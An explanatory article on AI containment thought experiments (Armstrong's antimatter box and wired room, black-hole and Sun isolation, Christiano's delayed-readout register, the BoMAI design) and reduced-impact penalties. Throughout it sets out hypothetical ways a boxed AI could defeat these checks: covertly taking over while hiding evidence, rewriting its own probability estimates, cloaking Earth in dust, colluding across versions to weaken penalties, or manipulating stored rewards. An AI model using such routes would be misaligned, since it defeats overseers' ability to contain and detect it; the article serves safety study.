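# Isolating an AI in a sealed box, a star or a black hole, and how information could still leak out

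## The three setups and the terms needed to discuss them

Isolation thought experiments in AI alignment theory imagine a very capable artificial intelligence almost completely cut off from the rest of the universe, with at most one narrow way to affect the future. They are part of AI control, the study of how people could get useful work out of a system that is more capable than they are and whose goals they do not fully trust. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described two detailed versions in 2013 on the discussion forum LessWrong. In one, a bomb destroys the AI after an hour, and in the other, the AI works in a private room with a single output wire. A reader then suggested the more drastic step of dropping AIs into black holes or the Sun.

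The underlying worry is that a goal that is harmless in a weak system can be disastrous in a strong one. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives some examples. An AI could satisfy the goal "filter spam" by shutting down the entire internet, and "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. In an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong compared the situation to playing chess against the computer Deep Blue, where he could predict that he would lose without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, if a superintelligent AI sets out to fill the universe with paperclips, the winner of the next American presidential election will hardly affect the outcome.

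One response is to add the missing safety conditions to the goal one by one. Armstrong instead left the goal simple and looked for a way to give the AI *reduced impact* (or low impact), meaning that switching it on makes little predictable difference to the future. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and of whom no record survives. If nobody today could tell from all the available evidence whether this person existed, the person's impact was probably very small.

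### The box and the bomb

The earlier of the two setups appears in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. An AI sits in a box with the task of building a paperclip. The box also contains machinery and tools, and Armstrong is generous with them: he includes anything an AI could use to make paperclips or to take over the universe. After one hour an antimatter bomb inside the box explodes and obliterates everything in it, the paperclip included. (Antimatter and ordinary matter annihilate each other on contact, which is why it makes such a thorough bomb.)

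A large mass of antimatter gas swirls chaotically around the box. In chaotic motion, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until nobody can predict the detailed outcome. Working out how the paperclip changed the later world would require tracing its effects through the explosion and then through the gas. Armstrong assumes that neither the AI nor its designers can do this calculation.

The box contains two AIs. A "master" AI runs from the start, has no manipulators, and can only write source code for a "disciple" AI that is still off. After thirty minutes, a random process produces a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. If it produces a 1, the master's code goes into the disciple, which then has half an hour with the tools before the bomb explodes. If it produces a 0, nothing happens. Armstrong wanted to compare the world with the AI against the world without it, and he thought it was risky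 to have a working AI imagine that nobody had ever turned it on. The random process puts the comparison in the master's future, as an ordinary question about whether a 1 or a 0 will come up.

By design, nothing useful comes out of this box. A reader pointed out that information about whether the AI had built the paperclip might still survive the explosion. If the designers learned that it had succeeded, they would probably continue their research, which would change the future. Armstrong replied with stricter conditions, under which nobody observes the AI and nobody is likely to detect the paperclip. He had offered the box as an unrealistic example to test whether the idea of reduced impact was sound enough to build on, and he left the problem of getting useful work out of the AI for later.

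### The private room and the wire

Armstrong took up that problem in November 2013, in *Reduced impact AI*. In its example, a comet is heading for Earth. The world's governments have built a giant laser on the Moon that could vaporise the comet, but they lack the data to aim it precisely. They ask a superintelligent AI, whose goal is a naive "save all humans", for the coordinates. The AI works in a room, again with enough tools to do whatever it likes, and one wire leads outside. If everything goes as Armstrong hopes, the AI sends the coordinates and nothing else. After an hour, its mind has been thoroughly overwritten, and the designers shake the room vigorously to scramble any other record of what happened there.

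The wire is the *output channel*, the one route by which the AI is allowed to affect the outside world. In this example it carries the laser coordinates. The designers choose what counts as the output channel. Armstrong considers adding a live camera feed of the AI at work, so that whatever people learned from watching it would also count as permitted, though he notes that the feed would not be safe to watch.

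Information on such a channel is measured in *bits*. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each further bit doubles the number of possible messages. Twenty bits can pick out one of about a million directions around a circle, which fixes an angle to a little over one arcsecond. Aiming a laser would take two such angles, or forty bits, which is about as much information as five typed characters.

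A *leak* is any influence the AI has on the outside that does not go through the output channel. It can be accidental, as when the electricity meter down the corridor runs faster whenever the AI is on, or deliberate, as when the AI walks out of the door. A leak need not do any harm. Armstrong imagines a variant in which a constant stream of paperclips pours into and out of the room, and the AI quietly adds a few more. The extra paperclips bypass the output channel, but if nobody keeps careful count, they would make no detectable difference fifty years later. He suggests that this kind of work might not need an output channel at all.

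The room has a simpler starting mechanism than the box. A *switching event*, which Armstrong writes as X, turns the AI on, but there is a small chance that it fails to happen ("not-X") and the AI stays off. His example is an electron travelling down a wire, which nearly always arrives. Armstrong and Levinstein have a signal pass through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The approach relies on comparing the future given X with the future given not-X, and if X were certain there would be no second case to reason about. The designers can still make X almost certain, because the probability of an outcome given not-X does not depend on how probable not-X was. This suits them, as they built the AI in order to use it. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that if the signal failed, the people outside would probably just try again, so the world given not-X would not stay free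 of the AI for long unless the definition somehow excluded later attempts.

### The black hole and the Sun

The suggestion about black holes and the Sun comes from two sentences in a reader's comment on *Reduced impact AI*. The reader was worried about how wide a range of messages the wire should allow. If the range were too narrow, the AI might have nothing useful to send, and the comet would then destroy it along with everything else. If the range were too wide, the AI could pursue its goal without limit through the permitted output. Some requests, such as asking for the design of another AI, might have no safe range at all. The reader then wished for a way to throw AIs into a special kind of black hole that "could only evaporate via a limited set of possibilities", which would match the permitted messages. The reader added that dropping the AIs into the Sun, with limited time to transmit,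 might even be enough.

A black hole is a region whose gravity is so strong that nothing, not even light, can escape across its boundary, the *event horizon*. Physicists predict that black holes still give off a very faint glow, *Hawking radiation*, and so lose mass until they evaporate. On the most natural reading of the comment, this evaporation would replace the wire. The AI falls in, and the hole can evaporate in only, say, a thousand different ways, each corresponding to one setting of the laser. The Sun would work more crudely, by limiting the AI to what it can transmit before the heat destroys it.

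The reader did not explain how anyone could restrict the ways in which a black hole evaporates. Armstrong's reply addresses most of the comment's other points but not this one. His post also assumes classical physics throughout, and Hawking radiation is a quantum effect, so the suggestion lies outside the framework it was meant to improve. Any assessment of the suggestion has to rest on what physicists know about stars and black holes, because the exchange contains no argument for it.

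### Walls that hide the AI

Armstrong says that neither the box nor the room is a prison. He writes that we should assume the AI could easily get out of the box and spread across the universe if it wanted to, and that the antimatter gas is there to erase small changes, "not to contain the AI". The AI in the room can move around and is not seriously confined. In both setups, the AI's own motivation is supposed to keep it from acting on the outside world. That motivation includes a penalty for making the future differ from the one in which the AI never ran.

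Such a penalty would be unworkable without the walls. If the designers switched the AI on in front of the press, the future would be quite different from one in which the switch failed, even if the AI did nothing for an hour. People would talk about it, rush to build more AIs and, as Armstrong adds, write philosophical papers. The AI would incur a large penalty that it could do nothing to reduce. Behind walls, with nobody watching and the evidence scrambled afterwards, the AI can leave the world as it would have been had the switch failed, and the penalty gives it a reason to do so. Armstrong and Levinstein likewise say that boxing prevents us from seeing that the AI is active, so that any visible impact comes from its decisions and not from its mere existence.

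The *light cone* limits how far the evidence could spread. The future light cone of an event is the set of all places and times that a signal from it could reach without travelling faster than light. One hour after the AI starts, traces of it could in principle be beyond the orbit of Jupiter, and after fifty years they could be anywhere within fifty light years. The box and the room require the AI's traces to be undetectable across the whole light cone, apart from whatever came down the wire.

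In the comments on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, a reader proposed a design that, unlike Armstrong's room, is meant to contain the AI physically. It puts a tonne of present-day computer hardware, without sensors or manipulators, on a spacecraft near Venus, inside layers of vacuum and metal shielding and surrounded by nuclear weapons. A separate system copies out a fixed number of bytes and transmits them to Earth. The weapons then explode before light could travel to Earth and back, which destroys the AI before it could receive any sign of what its message did. Nothing in this design depends on what the AI wants. The black hole and the Sun are closer to the spacecraft than to Armstrong's room, since they too would have to isolate the AI physically.

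### The question and the three views

Each of these schemes must meet two requirements to succeed. The designers must be able to confine the AI's influence to a channel they choose, since harmless output is no help if the AI can also escape another way. What passes through that channel must also be safe, since an AI in a leak-free room could still send coordinates that point the laser at a city. Armstrong claims to have addressed only the first requirement. He describes his design as an AI with "no back channels for action" rather than one of truly reduced impact, and he warns that the contents of the output channel are potentially very dangerous and need other precautions.

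Armstrong thinks the AI must be motivated to leave no trace outside the channel, since it could probably get through any wall that people built. Some of his readers thought this more elaborate than necessary. They thought it may be enough to seal the AI in physically, limit its output to a few bits, destroy it afterwards and give it goals that cover nothing beyond the hour it runs. This approach fits well with *delayed readout*, which means opening the box, or reading the AI's output, only after the period that its goals cover has ended. If an AI's goals concern only what happens before noon, the designers leave its message unread until one o'clock, when nothing the message brings about can count towards those goals.

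Sceptics argue that isolation strict enough to be safe also makes the AI useless, and that letting anything useful out makes the AI dangerous again. A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* raised the first objection about the paperclip: if the antimatter cloud screens off every small change inside the box, it will also destroy the paperclip when somebody goes to fetch it.

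## An AI that is motivated to leave no trace

To build safety into the AI's goal, Armstrong has to turn "leave no trace" into a numerical penalty that the AI can estimate for each of its plans. He tried several penalties from 2012 onwards, and he and Levinstein later refined them. The penalties all work in much the same way, which is easiest to see in the box with two AIs.

### The master and the disciple

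In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, the master AI may write any program for the disciple or leave the file empty, in which case the disciple never starts. Armstrong lets the master know every detail of the setup, so the setup doesn't depend on keeping secrets from it. X means that the random process copies the code into the disciple, and not-X means that the code stays where it is until the bomb destroys it.

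So before it writes anything, the master has to estimate, for each candidate program, how likely the program is to produce a paperclip and how much the later world would differ between X and not-X. Armstrong counts only differences in a region of spacetime that begins two hours after the start, an hour after the explosion. He also considers a wider region that includes everything in the universe except the box and its gas cloud during the experiment. Either way, the disciple can change whatever it likes inside the box during its half-hour without penalty.

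For each possible later world w, the master takes the difference between two of its own probabilities,

R(w) = |P(w | X) − P(w | not-X)|,

and adds up these differences over all worlds, with some reasonable weighting. The total is the *penalty function* R. If the disciple makes one paperclip and stops, the explosion and the gas should leave the two sets of probabilities almost identical, provided that the master cannot unravel chaos. If the disciple spreads across the galaxy, worlds that were next to impossible under not-X become likely under X, and R is large.

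### Weighing the task against the penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the AI's whole motivation as

U = u − μR.

Here u measures success at the task, and the *penalty weight* μ sets how much the penalty counts against it. Suppose that μ is 10, and that u is 1 if there is at least one paperclip and 0 if there is none. With some invented values for R, the master's options look like this:

| Plan | u | R | Score |
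|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make one paperclip | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.999 |
| Make one paperclip and take over the world | 1 | 0.49 | −3.9 |
| Make one paperclip, as judged by a smarter master | 1 | 0.12 | −0.2 |

The modest plan wins easily in the first three rows. In the last row, the master is cleverer than its designers believed and can foresee some effects of the paperclip that they thought nobody could predict. Its estimate of R rises to 0.12, which gives the paperclip a score below zero, so the master leaves the file empty. It would reject any other plan with R above 0.1 for the same reason. Armstrong calls this a great security feature, and it is probably the design's main attraction. In most schemes for controlling an AI, designers who underestimate how clever it is are in trouble, but here they just don't get a paperclip.

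The scheme depends on u having an upper limit. If u were the number of paperclips, a takeover that produced a trillion would score a trillion minus 4.9, and the penalty would be irrelevant. With u capped at 1, any plan with a weighted penalty above 1 scores below 0, and the AI can always score 0 by doing nothing. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used this point to defend the approach in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*. The penalty must reliably exceed 1 for a takeover and stay below 1 for something useful, but it does not have to measure how bad a takeover would be.

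Armstrong and Levinstein add that the AI should be able to get close to the maximum of u without much difficulty. This matters because, as one reader of the 2013 post warned, a difference between probabilities can look small when a plan has a small chance of an enormous impact. Suppose that a careful plan makes the paperclip nine times out of ten, and so scores 0.899. A reckless plan always makes it but has a one per cent chance of ending in a takeover. One per cent of 0.49 is 0.0049, so the reckless plan scores 0.951 and the AI prefers it. If the careful plan worked 999 times in 1,000, it would score 0.998 and the AI would prefer it instead. The AI therefore has less reason to gamble in this way when the task is easy.

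### Deciding which differences count

Comparing worlds in full detail would be useless, because a world that contains the running AI has probability zero if the AI stayed off, and a world without it has probability zero if the AI ran. Every plan would therefore seem to change everything. According to Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online encyclopaedia of alignment theory, if all actions already incur the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which one the AI chooses. The penalty could also appear to work during training, while the AI has a crude model of the world, and then fail once the AI learns enough physics to realise that everything it does disturbs every particle within reach.

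*Coarse graining* avoids this by treating worlds as the same when they agree on a chosen set of measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. If V stands for one complete set of values, the penalty is

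R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|,

the largest difference for any set. Nobody has to take these measurements, since they only define the categories in which the AI makes its estimates. The designers do have to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI itself. The AI's own electricity consumption would give it away at once, but the consumption of the whole county might hide it.

The number of variables matters because the designers do not know how the AI would misbehave. In the 2012 discussion, Armstrong compared a system that averaged over the variables to a guard who reports no intruders on any of the cameras, except for camera five, which is broken. He wanted a difference in one variable to count as much as a difference in all of them. An AI trying to take over would then have to keep billions of unrelated quantities from deviating.

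But the formula with the maximum may not achieve this. A billion variables divide the possible worlds into more categories than there are particles in the reachable universe, so each category has a tiny probability whether or not the AI runs. A takeover that left the details of the future unpredictable could shift all the probability to new categories without changing the probability of any single one by much. The 2013 version adds up the differences, so it would register the shift. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

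Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, recount an argument against using physics alone to define a large change. Suppose the AI's actions leave the Earth very slightly off balance, and within a billion years this noticeably shifts the orbits of the planets. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. The designers therefore have to choose variables that reflect what people care about, although reduced impact was supposed to spare them from spelling that out.

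Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring how important it is to know whether the AI ran. They take a large collection of goals, broad enough to include roughly everything people might value, and a large collection of facts about the world. For a goal v and some facts f, they compare how well v can expect to fare in the two cases:

R = max |E(v | f, X) − E(v | f, not-X)|,

where E stands for the expected value and the maximum runs over all the goals and sets of facts. If R is small, learning that the AI ran would hardly change anyone's expectations about anything they value. Armstrong had earlier suggested a related test in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, based on which facts matter most. In a normal year, the name of the next American president is more important than the fact that some complicated combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI is about to take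 over, the order is reversed. To pass this test, an AI would have to seize power using only facts that were going to be important anyway.

Later researchers mostly measured changes in the agent's abilities rather than in the state of the world. In the measures that Naiff and Goel review, an agent incurs a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals (*attainable utility*), or for losing the ability to bring about states it could have reached before (*reachability*). These measures don't require a list of things in the world to track, such as stock exchanges and moons. But an agent can get around a penalty on its own growing power by building a second agent, whose power the penalty doesn't cover.

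### An examiner fifty years later

The room with the wire relies on another measure, undetectability. In *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong imagines an investigator searching the future for evidence that the AI ever ran. The investigator is an idealised version of the AI itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, because a clever AI could fool a human and there might be no humans left to investigate. This investigator is hypothetical, and the real AI only has to estimate what it would conclude, much as a student can predict that a professor would spot an error that the student can't find.

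The examiner looks at a *future slice*, which consists of every point in spacetime fifty years ahead, thickened to about a metre. Nothing can get from the present to a date sixty years away without crossing it. The examiner receives the position and velocity of every particle in the slice, but with some noise added. In the classical physics that Armstrong assumes, perfect data about one moment would let an unlimited reasoner reconstruct the entire past, and no AI could hope to go unnoticed. If S stands for the noisy data and B for background knowledge from before the AI started, the strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio

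P(S | X, B) / P(S | not-X, B).

A ratio of a million would mean that the data are a million times more probable if the AI ran than if it did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that they are equally probable either way. The AI does not know S, since S depends partly on its next action, so it chooses the action with the lowest expected ratio. Armstrong admits that without a task, this is "a complicated way of making the AI do absolutely nothing". He therefore adds a task with a score between 0 and 1 and subtracts from that score the expected ratio multiplied by a weight, which serves the same purpose as μ.

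If the AI's expectations agree with the examiner's, it cannot push the expected ratio below 1 by planting evidence that it never ran. The expected ratio equals 1 only when the two futures look exactly alike. A high ratio is a more serious problem, because the denominator can be extremely small for strange futures that almost never happen without an AI. A tiny chance of one of these futures can dominate the calculation. According to Arbital, somebody once wrote a penalty with such a denominator on a whiteboard, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, could only wave his hands at it in horror. An agent with that penalty would spend all its effort making very improbable disasters slightly less probable.

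Armstrong and Levinstein use the absolute difference between the two probabilities instead, which cannot exceed 1. They also consider an examiner so powerful that it always finds the AI eventually. They give this examiner a random sample of the slice, a little at a time, and define R as the fraction of the data it needs before one hypothesis is ten times as likely as the other. A tiny sample would reveal an AI that had rebuilt the planet, but detecting one that had made a single paperclip might take nearly all of the data. Defined this way, R is larger for fainter traces, so it would have to be reversed before it could serve as a penalty.

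Readers of the 2013 post doubted that anyone could choose the right amount of noise. Too much would hide a takeover, and too little would let the examiner detect the AI whatever it did. Armstrong thought a wide range of noise levels would work. After fifty years, even slight noise would hide what had happened in the room, but no plausible amount would hide an AI expanding across the universe, if only because people would have recorded it and broadcast messages about it. Another reader suggested that the AI might plant something in the slice to deceive or corrupt the examiner. Armstrong answered that the examiner was an abstract definition, with no hardware to attack, but he agreed that the general worry deserved thought.

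### Exempting the wire

An AI that supplies the coordinates to save the Earth from a comet is bound to leave evidence that it ran. Both sides of the comparison therefore include, as background information, the fact that the message O came down the wire. The comparison then tests whether the slice contains any *further* evidence that the AI ran. If it does not, the AI has affected the world only through its output channel.

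This creates a puzzle, because an AI that never started would not have sent a message. Armstrong's solution is to connect the wire to an agitated gas whenever the AI stays off, so that random fluctuations produce a message. The message will nearly always be gibberish, but there is some chance that it will be exactly the coordinates the AI would have sent, and the AI must make the world resemble the one in which that happened. In that world the laser destroys the comet and people celebrate, so the AI incurs no penalty for either. But that world has no new factories on the Moon, so the examiner will notice if the AI sends the coordinates and then builds some.

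Daniel Dewey, another alignment researcher, pointed out a flaw in the first version of this. Somebody who read a perfect set of coordinates, and who knew that the switching event had failed, would not conclude that the gas had produced them by luck. It would be far more likely that something else, perhaps a stray cosmic ray, had switched the AI on. The not-X world would then contain a running AI as well, and the comparison would no longer constrain anything. Armstrong therefore specifies that in the not-X case the gas, and nothing else, produced the message. He writes this version of the message as Õ, and the final ratio is

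P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | not-X, Õ, B).

A reader thought this might move the problem without solving it. The chance of a gas typing a particular 100-byte message is about one in 10^241. Given those odds, the AI might conclude that aliens had manipulated the gas, or that it was living in a simulation, and would then be minimising its impact on a world that does not exist. The reader's best remedy was to keep messages very short and to ask for a long answer one bit at a time. For the forty bits needed to aim a laser, the odds are about one in a trillion, which makes luck a much more plausible explanation relative to aliens.

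### Hiding the evidence

A penalty for detectable change gives the AI a reason to hide what it has done. One reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* found a fairly harmless version, in which the disciple disables any sensors in the gas cloud, or sits idle until the last few seconds and then rushes to make its paperclip. Another found a much worse version, in which an honestly made paperclip might carry a large penalty because news of the success would itself change the future. The disciple could then do better by making the paperclip and carefully taking over the universe so that nobody ever found out about either. Raising the penalty would not help much, since it would rule out the honest paperclip along with the cover-up.

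Armstrong replied that R depends on what the AI can detect, not on what people can. The AI can distinguish a world it has secretly conquered from one in which it never ran. By its own probability estimates, a discreet takeover differs from inaction as much as a blatant one does, so the penalty is just as high. The reader was not convinced, and expected a sensible measure of difference to give a lower value to a world that looked nearly unchanged. A third participant said this hardly mattered, because even if a discreet takeover scored better than a blatant one, both would still be far worse than a single paperclip that nobody noticed.

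Armstrong's reply works for the penalty he was defending at the time, which uses the AI's own categories, but it is much weaker for coarse graining, where the designers choose the categories. If the AI conquered the world and then held all billion variables at their expected values, the conquered world and the untouched one would count as the same by definition. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an extremely powerful AI could do this once it had control. They rely on the variables to register the takeover while it is under way.

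Yudkowsky objected to the 2012 version on these grounds. He argued that an AI with a huge penalty on changes to the world would spread nanotechnology everywhere to force events back onto the path they would have taken without the AI. Armstrong responded by basing the penalty on the largest deviation at any moment, so that seizing control would count in full however well the AI reversed the changes afterwards. In Arbital's further examples, an AI that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the death rate constant, or alter its programmers' minds so that they carry on as though it had done nothing.

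Naiff and Goel attribute this behaviour to the baseline against which the AI's effects are measured. If the baseline is a world in which the AI never ran, the AI has a reason to undo any difference it has made, whatever harm that does. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes the incentive to reverse the past. But doing nothing can be dangerous, for example when a self-driving car is halfway round a bend.

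### Forty-nine years of freedom

The slice test applies to only one moment, fifty years in the future. A reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested that a sufficiently advanced AI could therefore run amok for forty-nine years and spend the last year undoing everything it had done.

Armstrong thought this close to impossible. The AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of forty-nine years that never happened, and populate the Earth with new people who had false memories of living through them. Light from the AI's first year of freedom would also be some forty-nine light years away by the time of the slice, and nothing could catch up with it. The AI could surround the solar system with mirrors to stop the light from escaping, but then it would have to hide the mirrors and the material they were made of. Armstrong also proposed making the examiner's data more precise with distance from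 the Earth, so that escaping light would be especially easy to read.

The reader had suggested a second slice at sixty years, to catch anything the AI had hidden from the first. Armstrong liked this and proposed a thicker slice, in which the examiner sees everything between the two dates, so the AI would have to keep up the pretence for a decade.

The reader then proposed a better trick, in which the AI would let the comet break up into a dense cloud of dust around the Earth. The dust would hide the planet from the rest of the universe for the whole forty-nine years, so the AI would only have to restore what lay inside. Armstrong called this an interesting thought that he would have to consider further. The trick exploits the exempted message, since the AI would use the coordinates it sent to create the dust cloud.

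Starting the slice an hour after the AI starts would leave it much less time for mischief. Armstrong accepted that this was possible if something highly destructive happened to the room at the end. He had chosen fifty years so that ordinary decay would remove the evidence, because he wanted to get away from bombs and antimatter. With less time for decay, the designers would have to destroy the room more thoroughly.

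### Choosing the penalty weight

If μ is too small, the AI ignores the penalty, and if it is too large, the AI does nothing. Suppose that in the example above, the honest plan makes a paperclip with probability 0.999 and a takeover raises this to 0.999999. With the earlier values of R, the AI prefers the takeover only if μ is below about 0.002, and does nothing only if μ is above about 10,000. In the wide range between these values, it follows the honest plan.

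The designers would not know where these limits lay, though. They could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something, but Armstrong and Levinstein doubt that this is safe. After a million steps in which the AI does nothing, the next step might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. One reader added that an AI that anticipated this procedure might refuse to act so that its successor would get a lower μ, and so on until the penalty hardly counted. Armstrong thought that designers could block such cooperation between versions with methods he had described elsewhere.

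There might also be no safe range for μ, which Armstrong and Levinstein regard as the central failure of tuning it. Suppose that news of the AI's success alone gives an honestly made paperclip an R of 0.3, while a takeover that conceals everything has an R of 0.2. Both score 1 for the task, so the takeover scores higher overall at every value of μ. The AI takes over if μ is below 5 and does nothing if it is above 5. The approach therefore depends on the answer to the cover-up objection, because a safe μ can exist only if hiding the AI's work gives a higher R than doing it openly. Exempting the output channel helps, since news that arrives through the wire no longer adds to R.

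### A goal that refers to the AI's own beliefs

In all these versions, the AI calculates R from its own probabilities. A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* noticed that an AI could easily abuse this by changing its probability estimates to zero for every world. R would then be zero too, and the AI could take over without penalty. Armstrong had assumed that the master could not directly change its own components, but he had also accepted that an AI with manipulators could freely hack itself. Naiff and Goel likewise find that the approach assumes the AI does not cheat by tampering with its own model of the world.

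It would help to define the penalty R in terms of the output of a particular piece of code, written out in full, so that rewriting the AI's actual estimator would leave R unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein warn against definitions like "the output of that box over there", because somebody can always tamper with a box. Even a good definition might fail if the AI could alter the data before they reached the estimator. They mention the argument that an AI committed to low impact would make sure its future versions shared the commitment, but do not find it fully reassuring.

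They also see a more general problem. An ordinary goal, such as having more paperclips, is about the world, and an agent that has it will usually want to keep it, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. U is not an ordinary goal, because R is partly about the agent's own estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein expect an agent with a goal like U to change it if it can, but they leave open what the new goal would be. Christiano, who defended the penalty against Yudkowsky, accepted that defining it through the AI's beliefs causes trouble. He was unsure whether the trouble was fatal, but thought it would at least limit where the method could be used, perhaps so much that the method would be unhelpful.

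## Sealing the AI, limiting what it cares about, and opening the box later

A penalty that covers the whole future must penalize every hidden takeover without preventing the AI from honestly making a paperclip. In the 2012 discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Paul Christiano described a much less demanding penalty. It covers a single hour, and nobody reads the AI's answer until that hour is over.

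### Christiano's register

The AI is in a well-insulated box. Its designers give it a task and a *register*, a small piece of computer memory for its answer. As in Armstrong's designs, the penalty is based on a comparison of the worlds with and without a switching event X, here a quantum event that can cancel everything the AI does. The penalty doesn't count anything that happens inside the box.

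| Time | What happens | What the penalty covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 minutes | The AI works and writes its answer in the register | Effects outside the box |
| 30 minutes | The designers shred everything in the box except the register | Effects outside the box |
| 30 to 60 minutes | The register stays where it is, unread | Effects outside the box |
| After 60 minutes | The designers take out the register and read it | Nothing |

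The delay solves a problem that readers had found with longer penalties. One reader imagined asking the AI whether a computer program ever stops. Unknown to the researchers, the answer proves a theorem that will lead to a new way of producing energy. Either answer would greatly change the future, and so would a refusal, since the researchers would realise that the question was important. In Yudkowsky's example, the answer predictably causes a researcher to break up with their partner, and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple. With Christiano's delay, these consequences begin only when somebody reads the register, so they add nothing to the penalty and the AI has no reason to prevent or repair them.

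The delay works better if the AI's task also ends with the hour. Suppose the AI wants people to press a reward button. If it cares whether they press it tomorrow, it will write whatever answer is most likely to make them press it. Christiano claimed only that the delay would limit such an AI to what it could fit in the register. If the AI cares about nothing after the hour, it has no reason to care what people later do with the register.

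But a goal that ends before anyone reads the answer needs some other way to tell good answers from bad ones. For a mathematical proof, a simple program inside the box could check each step. It is harder to see what could check a plan for curing a disease.

### Whether the penalty adds anything

Yudkowsky asked whether the proposal amounted to giving the AI a goal that covers only the next hour, letting it output N bits, and destroying the rest of the computer with an explosion. He wanted a case in which this simpler version fails and the more complicated one succeeds. As far as he could tell, the impact measure added no safety.

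Christiano replied with the example of an AI that has one hour to make some reward signal as likely as possible. In a paranoid scenario, it breaks out of the box and kills everyone to secure the signal. The one-hour limit does not discourage this, because the AI gets what it wants before the deadline, but the penalty does, because the killing changes the outside world within the hour. Christiano described the penalty as a formal version of "stay in the box". Another reader added a less dramatic case, in which the AI hacks into supercomputers for extra processing.

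The penalty is therefore most useful if the designers do not trust the walls of the box. Christiano said earlier in the discussion that good hardware containment would bring similar gains in simple cases like this one.

Christiano joined the argument mainly to show that tiny physical disturbances need not defeat such a penalty, and he was not recommending the scheme. He doubted that anyone could define "the next hour" or "the inside of the box" for an AI, or find a measure of difference that ignored a small local disturbance. He was also very sceptical that anyone could stop the AI from choosing its answer maliciously. One reader objected that an AI built only to give correct answers would have no malice. Another thought that Christiano must have meant indifference, since an AI with slightly wrong goals would choose answers that served those goals, whatever the effect on people.

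### An operator sealed in with the machine

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) turned a similar idea into an algorithm and proved a theorem about it. Their design locks a human judge in the room with the AI to assess its answers before they reach the outside world.

The agent is called BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. It is a *reinforcement learner*, which means it learns to choose the actions that earn it the most reward. The usual worry about a very capable reinforcement learner is that it could earn more by taking over the world and controlling its own reward than by doing its task.

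BoMAI runs in sessions called *episodes*, each with a fixed number of steps. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the room's only door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after 40, BoMAI loses up to 60 points. A time limit keeps the episode from going on forever. The door locks again when an operator starts the next episode.

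BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward, so no plan for the outside world can raise its total. Cohen and colleagues call an agent *unambitious* if power outside the room would not help it gain reward. The operator reads the answers straight away, so the delay applies only to everybody else. The operator is there to judge the results, not as a safety measure, because nobody knows how to write a program that could judge some tasks, such as proposing a promising research agenda.

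In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions in place of BoMAI. This avoids the danger of an agent that tries out something disastrous just to see what happens. BoMAI calls on the mentor with probability

p = min{1, η × IG},

where IG is the amount of information it expects to gain and η is a constant. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, p falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better.

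### Rewards stored in memory

The argument about the door shows that plans for the outside world would not help BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this. It starts without an accurate model of the world and must learn one from experience.

Experience may not be enough, because the rewards end up as numbers in the computer's memory, which can change. BoMAI might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting something, after leaving the room, that would eventually alter those numbers. It could model its reward as the number that the operator types (the typed-reward model) or as the number that the memory ends up holding (the stored-reward model). If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have predicted every past reward equally well. An agent that believes the stored-reward model might try to take over the world, whereas one that believes the typed-reward model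 has nothing to gain outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making BoMAI favour models that need little memory. Each model is a program that predicts what BoMAI will observe and what reward it will get. It has ℓ cells of memory to work with during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes, but it must produce an episode's rewards before that episode ends. The typed-reward model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is shut and bring it up to date afterwards. The stored-reward model has to work out what will happen outside before it can produce a reward, and all of that has to fit into the ℓ cells. A model's starting weight is proportional to

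β^ℓ,

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half and the stored-reward model needs 20 extra cells, it starts with about a millionth of the weight of the typed-reward model, other things being equal. As long as the two models keep making the same predictions, that ratio never changes.

A program can also store information in its internal states, outside the memory cells. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) revises the theory to include this, measuring a program's space as ℓ + log₂ S, where ℓ is the number of cells and S is the number of states. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell.

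### The safety theorem

Cohen and colleagues call a model *benign* if the reward it predicts does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the current episode have caused. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the model it considers most probable and plans with it. They prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

The proof works by elimination. With enough experience, BoMAI's favourite model becomes extremely accurate about the results of the actions BoMAI actually takes. If β is small enough, that model will also very probably end up using no more memory than a perfectly accurate model would. The authors then assume that any highly accurate model that is not benign uses more memory than the perfect one. A highly accurate model that uses no more memory than the perfect one must therefore be benign.

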